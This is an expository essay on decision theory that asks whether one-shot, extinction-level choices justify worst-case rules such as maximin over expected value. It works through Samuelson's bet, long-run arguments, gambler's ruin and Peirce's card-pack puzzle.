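# Do one-shot civilizational stakes justify lexical worst-case decision rules?

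## What expected value and worst-case rules ask of a chooser

When a chooser cannot foresee the results of a choice, the standard advice in decision theory is to weigh each possible result by its probability and take the option that does best on average. One version of that advice, expected utility theory, is the orthodox view according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). A rival rule is to take the option whose worst possible result is least bad.

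Expected value and worst-case rules often lead to the same choice. They lead to different choices when disaster is unlikely and eliminating the risk means giving up a lot. Some of the largest decisions a civilization could face, possibly including decisions about advanced AI, seem to fit this description, and they may also come only once. If the bad result is extinction, no later good results can make up for it. Some people conclude that such choices should be decided by the worst case rather than the average.

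### Options, states and outcomes

Decision theorists usually describe a choice by listing a few things. The *options* are what the chooser can do. The *states* are the ways the world might be, in respects that lie outside the chooser's control and affect how the options turn out. Each option, in each state, leads to an *outcome*, and outcomes are what the chooser cares about. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, illustrates this with someone who has an appointment to keep. On foot this person arrives a little late whatever happens. The bus gets there early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic. Rough numbers for how good each outcome is complete the picture:

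| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | −2 | 1 |
| Walk | −1 | −1 |

The table doesn't show how likely heavy traffic is. A *probability* expresses that likelihood as a number from 0 to 1. It may be an objective chance, as with dice, or only a measure of the chooser's confidence.

A choice is a decision under *risk* when the chooser has a probability for every state, and a decision under *ignorance* when the chooser has none. Some writers call the second kind "uncertainty", which Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, regrets because a roulette gambler who knows the odds is uncertain too. Bradley uses "ambiguity" for the cases in between, where the chooser knows something about the odds but too little to settle on one figure.

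### Expected value

The *expected value* of an option is the probability-weighted average of how good its outcomes are. Multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EV = (p₁ × v₁) + (p₂ × v₂) + … + (pₙ × vₙ)

Suppose heavy and light traffic are equally likely. The bus then has an expected value of (0.5 × −2) + (0.5 × 1) = −0.5, and walking has −1, so the bus is better. It stays better as long as the chance of heavy traffic is below two thirds.

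Maximizing expected value can favor caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a case in which a doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0, while drug A has 90. Jill should therefore prescribe drug A, even though she knows that one of the others would work better.

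A worst-case rule also favours drug A. If the drug were less effective, the two rules would differ once its result dropped below 0. Expected value would no longer favour it, but a worst-case rule would until its result fell to −100, which is as bad as dying.

*Expected utility*, which people often confuse with expected value, is the same kind of average, but over utilities instead of values. Part of the reason for using utilities goes back to a 1738 example from Daniel Bernoulli, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*. A lottery ticket offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man does well to pay 9,000 ducats for it and a pauper does not, because the same coins matter more to the pauper. So the average number of ducats is a poor guide to what either should do.

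Modern theorists let utilities represent a person's preferences among gambles, whatever the reasons for those preferences. An outcome twice as good as another then need not have twice the utility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral decisions. Unlike someone who maximizes expected value, someone who maximizes expected utility can therefore be averse to risk, even to risk over things that are good in themselves.

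### Worst-case rules

*Maximin*, the simplest worst-case rule, selects the option whose worst possible outcome is best and ignores everything else. The worst outcome is −2 for the bus and −1 for walking, so maximin favours walking. Bradley notes that it would still favour walking if the bus in light traffic were worth 1,000, and calls the rule "unduly pessimistic". Probabilities make no difference either. If heavy traffic came one day in a thousand, the worst outcome of taking the bus would still be −2.

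The origin of maximin helps explain why it ignores probabilities. Gustafsson traces the rule to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1950, and textbooks usually present it as a rule for decisions under ignorance, where the chooser has no probabilities to use. When probabilities are available, using maximin means discarding information, and a defender of the rule needs to give a reason for doing so.

Maximin also has a flaw that even its friends would want to repair. Add medium traffic to Bradley's example, along with the option of driving:

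| | Heavy traffic | Medium traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Drive | −2 | 1 | 1 |

Driving is never worse than taking the bus, and in medium traffic it is better. Maximin still ranks them equally because their worst outcomes are the same. *Leximin* also compares worst outcomes first, but it breaks ties by comparing the next worst, and so on until the options differ. Here the second-worst outcomes are −2 for the bus and 1 for the car, so leximin ranks driving higher. Leximin is a family of rules that differ in how they treat probabilities.

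"Leximin" is short for "lexicographic maximin", after the way a dictionary orders words. "Azure" comes before "baby" because A comes before B, whatever letters follow. Later letters count only when the earlier ones are the same. Similarly, one consideration has *lexical priority* over another when no amount of the second can make up for any loss of the first. Few people live by such a ranking. Many would deny that any chance of death is worth taking for $10, yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the same people would presumably cross a street, which carries some risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

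Leximin has a separate problem under ignorance, because its ranking of options can depend on how finely the states are described. Suppose one option pays 2 in the first state and 1 in the second, while another pays 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Leximin ranks them equally. If the second state is then split into two states that differ in nothing anyone cares about, the payoffs become 2, 1, 1 and 1, 2, 2, and leximin prefers the second option. Treating all states as equally likely and averaging the payoffs has the same problem, so it is not specific to worst-case rules. Gustafsson proves that any rule for choice under ignorance must either have this problem or violate one of four other appealing conditions. Maximin avoids the problem, but only because of the flaw shown by the bus and car example.

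### A 1% risk of losing everything

A single gamble shows how much the rules can differ. Suppose a chooser has a 99% chance of keeping something worth 100 and a 1% chance of ending with 0. Someone offers to exchange this gamble for a smaller but certain amount. What is the smallest amount the chooser should accept?

The expected value of the gamble is (0.99 × 100) + (0.01 × 0) = 99. A chooser who goes by expected value accepts any sure amount above 99 and refuses anything below it. So this chooser will give up at most 1 of the original 100.

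Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, so the 99 doesn't affect the choice. Because the gamble's worst outcome is 0, a chooser who follows maximin takes any sure amount above 0 instead.

| Sure amount on offer | Given up, out of 100 | Expected value | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5 | 0.5 | Exchange | Exchange |
| 99 | 1 | Indifferent | Exchange |
| 90 | 10 | Keep the gamble | Exchange |
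| 50 | 50 | Keep the gamble | Exchange |
| 1 | 99 | Keep the gamble | Exchange |

Under maximin, a chooser will give up any amount short of the full 100 to avoid the risk of getting nothing. Leximin gives the same choice in every row because the worst outcomes never tie, so the comparison ends with them. The two rules differ only if the sure amount is 0. Maximin then ranks a certainty of nothing equal to a 99% chance of 100, whereas leximin also compares the next-worst outcomes and ranks the gamble higher.

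The gap between the two rules widens as the risk shrinks. If the chance of ending at 0 rather than 100 is p, a chooser who maximizes expected value will give up at most 100 × p to eliminate that risk, which is 0.0001 when p is one in a million. The most a maximin chooser will give up stays the same however small the risk is.

Risk aversion can bring expected-utility choices closer to maximin, but the two rules still differ. An extremely risk-averse expected-utility chooser might assign a utility of 0 to getting 0, 1 to getting 100, and 0.995 to a sure 50. This person would take the sure 50 over a gamble with a 99% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of 0, because the gamble's expected utility is only 0.99. They would give up half of the possible 100 to avoid a 1% risk. But if that risk fell to one in a thousand, the gamble's expected utility would rise to 0.999 and the same person would choose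 it. Someone following maximin would still take the sure 50, even if the risk were one in a billion.

In the civilizational version, 100 stands for a future that goes well, 0 for one that ends in catastrophe, and the sure amount for a safe but diminished future. A chooser who follows maximin prefers the safe future, however diminished, as long as it is better than catastrophe.

### The argument from a single choice

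Why would anyone want a rule with that consequence? The argument under examination runs as follows:

1. What justifies choosing by expected value is how well it works out over many choices.
2. This choice will happen only once.
3. So expected value has no authority over this choice.
4. So the worst possible outcome should decide it.

The opening steps are strong, and people who accept expected value recognize this too. In *On expected utility, part 1*, Joe Carlsmith compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving a thousand. The gamble saves ten lives in expectation. It would save about ten times as many people over a huge number of independent choices, but taken once, it will probably save nobody. Carlsmith writes that the argument from repetition is "silent" if this is the only choice a person will ever make. Some real choices also rarely repeat. The Stanford Encyclopedia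 of Philosophy entry on expected utility mentions careers, marriages and where to live, which people decide a handful of times at most.

Carlsmith nevertheless favours something like expected-value reasoning for these choices, including the choice to spend a career on preventing an unlikely catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks other arguments support the rule even if the argument from repetition fails. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* offers one simple candidate that does not depend on repetition: a good rule should take account of every outcome an act might have, and give more weight to the likelier ones. Long-run arguments have also fallen somewhat out of favour, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022). Whether expected value should guide a choice therefore depends on these other arguments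 as well as on whether the choice repeats.

Even if expected value has no authority over a single choice, it doesn't follow that the chooser should adopt a worst-case rule. *A Comment on Expected Utility Theory*, a forum post, also holds that expected value makes sense only because it maximizes winnings in the long run, but it proposes a different rule for choices that do not repeat, which is to act on the most likely scenario if its probability is overwhelming (around 90% or more). In the 99/1 gamble, the most likely outcome is keeping the 100, so someone following this rule would turn down a sure 99.9 and give up nothing to remove the risk, whereas someone following maximin would give up almost everything. Both rules start from the failure of the long-run defence, so that failure is not a reason to choose maximin over the other rule.

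A chooser who gets past both tests still faces the objection that the resulting rule is incoherent. This is more serious than Bradley's charge of pessimism, which a cautious person might happily accept. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any chance of sudden death, however tiny, for a chance at the second bar. These preferences violate Continuity, one of the axioms behind expected utility, and Gustafsson argues that they are irrational. Many of the book's arguments are *money pumps*, which are sets of offers, known in advance, that lead a chooser to pay for something that could have been kept for free. Gustafsson says the case against the candy-bar preferences is only almost a money pump. How serious the objection is for a worst-case rule depends on which version of the rule the chooser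 adopts.

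## The long-run argument for expected value and the choices it does not cover

The long-run argument for expected value rests on a theorem called the *law of large numbers*. If someone takes the same gamble repeatedly and no result affects the next, then the more times they take it, the more likely their average result is to be close to the gamble's expected value. So if two people face the same pair of options many times, the one who always chooses the option with the higher expected value will almost certainly finish ahead of the one who always chooses the other.

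That fact is about whole series of gambles, so it leaves open what to do about a gamble that comes only once and whether "almost certainly" is good enough when the rare bad series is very bad.

### Samuelson's bet

Economists have argued about both points since *Risk and Uncertainty* (Samuelson, 1963) described a bet that Paul Samuelson offered some colleagues over lunch. They would win $200 if they called one coin toss correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One colleague declined because he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200, but he said he would take a hundred such bets.

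The numbers make his answer look sensible. One bet has an expected value of $50 and loses money half the time. Its standard deviation, the typical distance of results from the average, is $150. Over 100 independent bets, the expected value is $5,000. Because wins and losses partly cancel, the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of bets, to $1,500. The colleague would lose money overall only if he won 33 tosses or fewer. Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?* puts the chance of that at 1 in 2,300.

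| | One bet | 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $50 | $5,000 |
| Standard deviation | $150 | $1,500 |
| Chance of losing money | 50% | 0.04% |
| Largest possible loss | $100 | $10,000 |

Samuelson thought the colleague was making a mistake. A hundred bets make a loss much less likely, but they also make the largest possible loss a hundred times bigger (bottom row). If losing $100 hurts too much to risk, losing $10,000 should hurt much more, and the probability of that loss is tiny but not zero.

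Samuelson backed this up with a proof. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he could have during the series. After 99 tosses, he would rather not play the hundredth, whatever the results so far, so he prefers 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning, he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none. If he maximizes expected utility, he must therefore refuse the series as well as the single bet.

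The assumption about wealth is much stronger than it looks. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma 2019) shows that, for someone who meets it, an extra dollar after a gain of $2,000 is worth at most 0.2% of what a dollar is worth after a loss of $100. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long series might be worth taking if single bets became acceptable at higher incomes, as long as the penalty for losses at lower incomes did not become infinite. *Adding Risks* (Ross 1999) then showed that an expected-utility chooser can accept a long series of good bets while refusing each one alone, and that this is "quite usual".

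Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, has since countered that a longer series of bets can be harder to accept. The people in Whelan's model become less averse to risk as they get richer, a standard assumption in economics, and never take bets that could leave them with less than nothing. With one common utility function, a person must have $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets and $1,103 to accept eleven. Utility in this model falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so even a very small chance of losing nearly everything can outweigh a large and likely gain. Ross's result requires a limit on how steeply utility falls as losses grow. So the dispute is partly about how bad the worst series would be, which is also what worries people about civilizational choices.

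Samuelson thought his colleague's instinct was partly right, but that the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets risking $1 to win $2. The chance of an overall loss would still be 0.04%, but he could lose at most $100. Dividing one risk into many small independent ones makes it safer in a way that taking on more risks of the original size does not. It is hard to see how anyone could divide a choice on which a civilization's whole future depends.

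The colleague's stated reason, that he was virtually sure to come out ahead, has a further problem. Taken as a general rule, it means preferring whichever option will probably leave one better off, and Samuelson shows that such preferences can be circular. Suppose gamble X offers a 51% chance of gaining 1 and a 49% chance of losing 100, while gamble Z offers a 51% chance of losing 1 and a 49% chance of gaining 100. The rule ranks X above doing nothing and doing nothing above Z, but it also ranks Z above X, because Z turns out better about 74% of the time. A defence of expected value must therefore account for the size of the possible loss as well as its small probability.

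### Choices that differ from one another

Hardly anyone faces the same gamble a hundred times, so if the long-run argument needed exact repetition, it would fail for nearly every real choice, not just civilizational ones. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* (Schwarz, 2018) shows how to make the argument without exact repetition.

Schwarz first answers a different complaint, that the law of large numbers only describes the limit, by pointing out that frequencies usually get close to probabilities much earlier. If an outcome has a probability of one half, there is about a 97% chance that it comes up between 40% and 60% of the time in 100 trials. The complaint relies on the fact that someone could do the worst possible thing in the first 10¹⁰⁰ decisions, maximize expected utility from then on, and still have the same average in the limit as someone who maximized it throughout.

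To drop the repetition, suppose that someone faces n decisions of any kind and has a strategy that selects one option in each. Write U₁ for the utility the strategy yields in decision 1, U₂ for decision 2, and so on, and T for the total. If the decisions are independent, then:

mean of T = mean of U₁ + mean of U₂ + … + mean of Uₙ

variance of T = variance of U₁ + variance of U₂ + … + variance of Uₙ

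The mean of each U, the utility from a single decision, is the expected utility of the option selected. The mean of the total, T, is the sum of these expected utilities. Under some further conditions, the *central limit theorem* implies that T roughly follows a bell curve around its mean. So choosing the highest expected utility each time is likely to produce a high total, even if no two decisions are alike.

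The philosopher Alexander Pruss, commenting on the post in 2022, objected that the total does not converge on its mean. In Samuelson's case the typical gap between them grows from $150 for one bet to $1,500 for 100. Only the gap per bet shrinks, and people care about totals. Schwarz replied that in a finite life the total only needs to be fairly close to its mean. That seems right for this purpose, because a spread of $1,500 is small relative to an expected gain of $5,000, while the $150 spread on a single bet is three times the expected gain of $50.

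A risk-averse person may still be unconvinced, since risk aversion means giving extra weight to the unlikely bad series. Zhao (2021), in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, tries to convince that person. In Zhao's example, an official must choose between two responses to a disease that has infected 1,000 people. The risky response has an even chance of saving everyone or no one, and the safe response is certain to save 400. The risky response has the higher expected value, 500 lives to 400, but Zhao grants that many of us would choose the safe one and that this seems permissible.

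Suppose there are 100 independent cases like this. The risky policy saves fewer people overall only if it succeeds fewer than 40 times, which has a probability of about 1.8%. (Zhao gives 2.8%, which includes ties at exactly 40 successes.) Zhao doesn't think this settles the matter, because telling risk-averse people that the bad outcome is improbable comes close to assuming that they shouldn't be risk-averse.

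Zhao relies instead on the principle of *long-run preference*, a claim about what such people themselves prefer over the long run. It concerns two series of gambles, A and B, in which every gamble in A has a higher expected value than its counterpart in B. If the series are long enough and "well-behaved", and the gambles are independent, then any rational chooser who is not extraordinarily risk-averse prefers all of A to all of B.

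Zhao takes the boundary of extraordinary risk aversion from Ross's theorem, which requires that the chooser's utility not fall exponentially, or faster, as results get worse. Suppose the utility of gaining x dollars is −e^(−0.005x), so that doing nothing has a utility of −1. The expected utility of Samuelson's bet is then −1 × [(0.5 × e^(−1)) + (0.5 × e^0.5)], or about −1.0083, and this chooser refuses. Adding up the winnings multiplies the exponentials, so 100 independent bets have an expected utility of about −(1.0083¹⁰⁰), or −2.3. Longer series are even worse, so this chooser refuses a series of any length. Zhao also describes a person with a much steeper function of this type, who would rather lose $50 for certain than face a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of losing $100.

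Zhao's argument also does not apply to someone who uses maximin for every choice. The worst result of 100 bets is a loss of $10,000, so this person rejects the series just as they reject a single bet, and Samuelson notes that making the series longer won't change that. The argument does apply to someone who accepts expected value in a long series and turns to the worst case only because a choice comes once.

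### From the series to the single choice

Suppose such a person would rather choose by expected value throughout life than play safe throughout life. Zhao argues that this preference should govern what they do today, because even a choice that never recurs is one of the many they make in life. If they play safe every time, on the grounds that each occasion is different, they end up with the lifetime of safe choices they did not want.

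Zhao recommends *resolute choice*, which means adopting a plan at the start and keeping to it even when one would otherwise prefer to depart from it. The main alternative, *sophisticated choice*, means predicting one's later choices and doing the best one can given those. A moderately risk-averse person who chooses this way knows that they will play safe at the last decision of their life, because nothing comes after it. Knowing that, they may also prefer to play safe at the decision before it, and so on back to the first. They end up with the safe series, although they preferred the risky one and could have had it.

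Zhao also applies the argument to groups. Hundreds of disease agencies around the world face decisions like the official's. If they all play safe, even moderately risk-averse officials would not want the overall result. Zhao concludes that each official should follow the rule that would be best if everyone followed it, and that an official who makes an exception is claiming a privilege that nobody else has.

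Thoma reaches a similar result about risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak developed to allow for more kinds of risk aversion. In this theory, a chance p of improving on the worst result can count for less than p. If it counts for p², Samuelson's bet is worth −100 + (0.5² × 300) = −25, and the chooser refuses it. But the same chooser accepts any package of three or more such bets, and values a package of a hundred at over $4,000. Someone like this who plans for a lifetime of small gambles, and keeps to the plan, will behave almost as if they were not averse to risk.

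The step from a series of choices to a single choice is open to objections. Zhao concedes that a person near the end of life may have too few decisions left for the argument to apply. One could also ask why an old person should feel bound by a plan they adopted when much younger. Zhao replies that people who never let long-term preferences guide them hardly think of themselves as persisting over time. Not everyone will accept that reply, and whether resolute choice is defensible matters again when its defenders use it to avoid money pumps.

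The long-run argument also requires a long enough series of choices. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101 people. The gamble has a slightly higher expected value, 1.01 against 1. If a chooser's utility is the square root of the number of people cured, the safe option remains preferable until the choice has come up more than 2,540 times. With a logarithmic utility function, the threshold is about 5,060. Few people face that many decisions about curing blindness, although other independent gambles also count towards the total.

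Even so, the third step of the argument from a single choice is weak, because it relies on uniqueness alone. A person may take up a particular career only once, but that choice belongs to a long series of other gambles, and if Zhao is right, this is enough for the long-run argument to cover it. A choice therefore needs some feature besides uniqueness to fall outside that argument.

### A choice that outweighs all the others

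Suppose the colleague adds one more bet to his hundred, on the same terms but 1,000 times larger, so that he wins $200,000 or loses $100,000. The small bets can bring in at most $20,000 and cost at most $10,000 in total, so they can't reverse the result of the large one. His chance of an overall loss rises from 0.04% to 50%, the same as if he had made only the large bet.

It takes less than a factor of 1,000 to do this:

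| Size of the extra bet, relative to the others | Possible loss on it | Chance of an overall loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 0.03% |
| 10 | $1,000 | 0.2% |
| 20 | $2,000 | 0.9% |
| 50 | $5,000 | 23% |
| 100 | $10,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 50% |

An extra bet 20 times the usual size does little harm. The other hundred bets together earn $5,000 on average, and they stop protecting the bettor when the possible loss on the extra bet gets close to that amount.

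Both stronger versions of the long-run argument exclude this case. Schwarz excludes it through Lindeberg's condition, a technical requirement of the central limit theorem, which roughly means that no single decision may supply more than a small share of the total variance. The bet that is 1,000 times larger supplies 99.99% of it. Schwarz says the exclusion is not "too unrealistic", which is fair for everyday life. Zhao excludes the case with the word "well-behaved", and gives the example of a choice between saving 400,000 people for certain and an even chance of saving a million or no one, set among the decisions an ordinary person faces. Zhao later concedes that the argument creates no obligation to maximize expected value when the stakes of one decision far exceed the combined stakes of all the rest. This matters little for Zhao's paper, which is about nearly all agents and nearly all decisions,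 but the excluded case is the one that matters for a civilization facing a choice with everything at stake.

In another of Zhao's cases, an avalanche has trapped ten hikers, and a rescuer can either save four for certain or take an even chance of saving all ten or none. Suppose the rescuer is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the total number of lives saved. If this decision is considered alone, the rescuer chooses the safe option, since √4 = 2 while 0.5 × √10 is about 1.58. Now suppose the rescuer's other decisions will save 10,000 people whatever happens here. The safe option gives √10,004, or about 100.020. The gamble gives (0.5 × √10,010) + (0.5 × √10,000), or about 100.025, so the rescuer now takes the gamble, as expected value recommends.

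If both options are scaled up in the same proportion while the 10,000 stays fixed, the gamble stays ahead until it offers an even chance of saving about 44,400 people against a certainty of saving about 17,800. Beyond that point the rescuer again chooses the certain option. The rescuer has fairly mild risk aversion, and follows expected value in small decisions but not in decisions several times larger than everything else put together.

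Wilkinson argues more generally that however many other decisions a moderately risk-averse person faces, the disagreement returns at high enough stakes. His examples include Harry Truman's decision about using nuclear weapons on Japan and Norman Borlaug's decision to research new breeds of wheat. He adds that even if two theories agree about nearly everything else, the few exceptions matter a lot when they are the decisions it is most important to get right.

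A defender of the long-run argument could try to add other people's decisions to the series. One epidemic may outweigh everything else in a single official's career, but the group version of Zhao's argument covers many officials together. This works as long as there is a larger pool of comparable decisions, and nobody knows of one for decisions about the whole future of humanity.

### Risks that rise and fall together

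The calculations so far also depend on the bets being independent. Zhao points out that if a single toss settles all 100 bets, the colleague has an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000. Nobody who refused one bet would want all 100 on those terms.

Much weaker connections between the bets also make an overall loss more likely. Suppose the correlation between any two bets is 0.1, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always win or lose together. The expected total is still $5,000, but the standard deviation rises from $1,500 to 150 × √(100 × (1 + 99 × 0.1)), or about $4,950. If the totals still follow a rough bell curve, the chance of an overall loss is about 16%. Adding more bets doesn't solve the problem. The standard deviation of the average result never falls below about $47 per bet, against an average gain of $50, whereas it would shrink towards zero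 if the bets were independent.

Correlation of this sort arises when many decisions depend on the same assumption. Zhao accepts that the argument does not extend to uncertainty about which moral theory is true, because the same theory is true on every occasion. Similarly, a government that relies on one climate model in a hundred decisions does not get a hundred independent chances of being right. Schwarz mentions versions of the central limit theorem that allow for some dependence, so a little correlation need not defeat the argument. But many other choices offer less protection than they seem to if they would all go wrong for the same reason.

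### Losses that end the series

Sometimes a bad result ends all further choices. Schwarz illustrates this with *gambler's ruin*. A gambler starts with £1 and can bet everything on each toss of a fair coin, getting back three times the stake on heads and nothing on tails. Each bet multiplies the gambler's expected wealth by 1.5, so someone who maximizes expected money always bets. After ten tosses the expected wealth is about £58. That average comes entirely from a 1 in 1,024 chance of having £59,049; otherwise the gambler has nothing. Schwarz's argument assumes that earlier choices don't affect which decisions come later, but here they do.

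Extinction has the same structure. A civilization that takes a 1% risk of extinction 100 times has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of surviving, which is about 37%. Suppose that each time it survives, the value of its future goes up by 2%. An expected-value maximizer would take every one of these risks, since 0.99 × 1.02 is slightly more than 1. After 100 of them, the expected value of the future is about 2.7 times what it was, but there is a 63% chance that the civilization is extinct. After 1,000, the expected value is more than 17,000 times higher, but the chance of survival is about 1 in 23,000.

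Repetition brings the likely result closer to the expected one in Samuelson's case but drives them apart in this case, so a defence of expected value that appeals to likely long-run results counts against it here. Pruss makes a related point with series in which every gamble has a positive expected value but the chooser is almost sure to lose without limit. If long-run success is the reason to maximize expected value, long-run failure ought to be a reason not to. Schwarz is undecided about such cases and allows that perhaps one shouldn't always maximize expected utility.

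### Comparing the stakes

It is therefore better to compare a choice's stakes with those of all the chooser's other choices than to ask whether it will recur. The long-run argument covers even a choice that happens only once if the expected gains from the others are several times the possible loss, the risks are mostly independent, and the chooser will survive to receive those gains. Many unique decisions meet these conditions. A city that builds a single harbour in its history also makes thousands of other decisions, and it can recover from a bad harbour.

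The long-run argument for expected value does not cover a choice if the chance of ending up worse off overall stays close to the chance that this one choice goes badly, however many other choices are added to the series. A choice that risks extinction is an example, because the possible loss includes everything that later choices could have gained. Whether any decision about advanced AI has such stakes is a question of fact.

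## Reasons for expected utility that do not depend on repetition

If the long-run argument were the only reason to care about probabilities, someone facing a single choice with everything at stake would have no reason to prefer a likely good result to an unlikely one. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce noticed this problem in his 1878 essay "The Doctrine of Chances".

### Peirce's two packs of cards

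Peirce imagines a man who must draw one card from one of two packs. One pack holds 25 red cards and 1 black, and the other holds 25 black and 1 red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black card eternal misery, so he can never repeat the draw. His chance of happiness is about 96% with the mostly red pack and about 4% with the other. Peirce thought it would be folly to deny that the man should choose the mostly red pack, but found it hard to say why.

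The difficulty came from Peirce's view that probability is a proportion over an indefinitely long series of cases, so it has no meaning for one draw. If the man chose the mostly red pack and drew the black card, knowing that he had acted reasonably would not console him. Peirce thought a lifetime of risks has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it is still a finite series whose average may not match the probabilities.

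Peirce's solution was that people can reason logically only if they care about more than their own fate. An unlimited community that follows the probabilities will do better over all its choices, and someone who identifies with that community has a reason to follow them too. The man with the cards can do this without being heroically selfless himself, as long as he sees that a person who cared equally about everyone in his position would draw from the mostly red pack, and imitates that person. Peirce added that this requires hoping the community will last beyond any date one could name.

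Extinction is a problem for this solution, as it is for the group version of Zhao's argument, because it would end the community that is supposed to supply the long run. Peirce's community also included any other intelligent beings we might come into contact with, so his solution might still work if many civilizations face similar choices, but nobody knows whether they do.

Putnam makes a simpler objection in *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics* and in his 1987 book *The Many Faces of Realism*. He would choose the better pack to avoid eternal misery himself, not to support a rule that benefits mankind. He also raises the difficulty Zhao concedes, that a reason based only on the long run should fade near the end of life. Putnam thinks people ought to act on the probabilities even in an unrepeatable case, but he can't explain why and says, borrowing a phrase from Wittgenstein, that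 this is where his "spade is turned". Cheng replies in *Peirce’s Puzzle and Logical Sentiment* that Putnam misreads Peirce, whose "logical sentiment" is neither altruism nor self-interest. Even so, the man hardly seems to need any special sentiment to see which pack is better.

Russell offers a further explanation in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* by combining two principles that most decision theorists accept. *Dominance* means that an option is at least as good as another if it is certain to turn out at least as well. *Stochasticism* means that two options are equally good if they give the same outcomes the same probabilities.

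We can apply these principles to Peirce's packs by numbering the cards in each pack from 1 to 26, with card 1 red in both packs, card 26 black in both, and cards 2 to 25 red in one pack and black in the other. If the same random number decides which card the man gets from either pack, the mostly red pack never gives him a worse result, and it gives him a better one for 24 of the 26 numbers. Drawing from shuffled packs gives the same probabilities, so by Stochasticism the mostly red pack is the better choice there too, even if he draws only once.

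Maximin, by contrast, ranks the two packs equally, because the worst outcome of each is eternal misery. *Possibility leximin*, which compares lists of possible outcomes and ignores their probabilities, also ranks them equally. Of these three rules, only *stochastic leximin*, which first minimizes the probability of the worst outcome, favours the mostly red pack. So anyone who is sure that the mostly red pack is better in Peirce's case already thinks that probabilities matter in a choice made only once.

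The case is easy because both packs offer the same two outcomes. It does not show when to accept a lower chance of success for a better prize.

### Four axioms about preferences

In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that does cover such trade-offs. In a common modern version, it rests on four axioms about a person's preferences among gambles:

- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
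- *Transitivity*: if the person prefers A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- *Independence*: a preference between two gambles survives when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.
- *Continuity*: no outcome is so bad that a small enough chance of it could never be worth taking for a gain.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility. The proof turns every gamble into a version of Peirce's choice. For the cautious person from earlier, whose outcomes range from 0 to 100, we can give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. By Completeness and Continuity, this person finds a sure 50 exactly as good as some gamble between 100 and 0. If that gamble has a 99.5% chance of paying 100, the utility of 50 is 0.995.

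Now we offer this person an even chance of 50 or 100. Independence allows us to replace the 50 with the gamble they find equally good. This leaves a gamble between only 0 and 100, in which the chance of getting 100 is (0.5 × 0.995) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.9975, which is also the expected utility of the original gamble. The same procedure works for any other gamble, so the better of two gambles is the one that gives the higher chance of the best outcome, as with the two packs.

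None of the axioms involves repetition. They apply to a person's preferences at one time, even if that person will choose only once. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did treat probabilities as long-run frequencies, which might seem to bring back Peirce's difficulty. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, avoids it by deriving both utilities and personal probabilities from a person's preferences among acts. In place of Independence, Savage uses the *sure-thing principle*. Roughly, if someone would choose an act on learning that an event will happen, and also on learning that it won't, they should choose the act without knowing which.

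Some defenders support the axioms with money pumps, but their appeal can also be direct, and so can the objections to them. Savage discusses a famous objection from the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble B | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
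| Gamble C | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble D | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B because they don't want even a 1% risk of missing out on a fortune. Many of them also prefer D to C because the chances of winning are nearly equal and D has the larger prize. But in each comparison, both options pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. On the other tickets, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D, so no assignment of utilities can produce both preferences. Savage accepts that anyone who keeps both after careful thought must abandon or modify the sure-thing principle.

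Dislike of that 1% risk is close to the feeling behind worst-case rules. But it is weaker than maximin, since many people who prefer A would presumably switch to B if the risk were small enough.

Putnam doubts Completeness. He imagines someone torn between an ascetic, religious life and a life of pleasure. This person prefers one of two possible lovers to the other, but has no preference between the religious life and the life of pleasure with either lover. A decision theorist might argue that such a person would agree to swap the better lover for the religious life, and then the religious life for the worse lover. Putnam replies that this overlooks how much it matters to make such a choice oneself. A civilization could likewise be unable to rank two very different futures, but that wouldn't support a worst-case rule, which also has to rank outcomes to find the worst.

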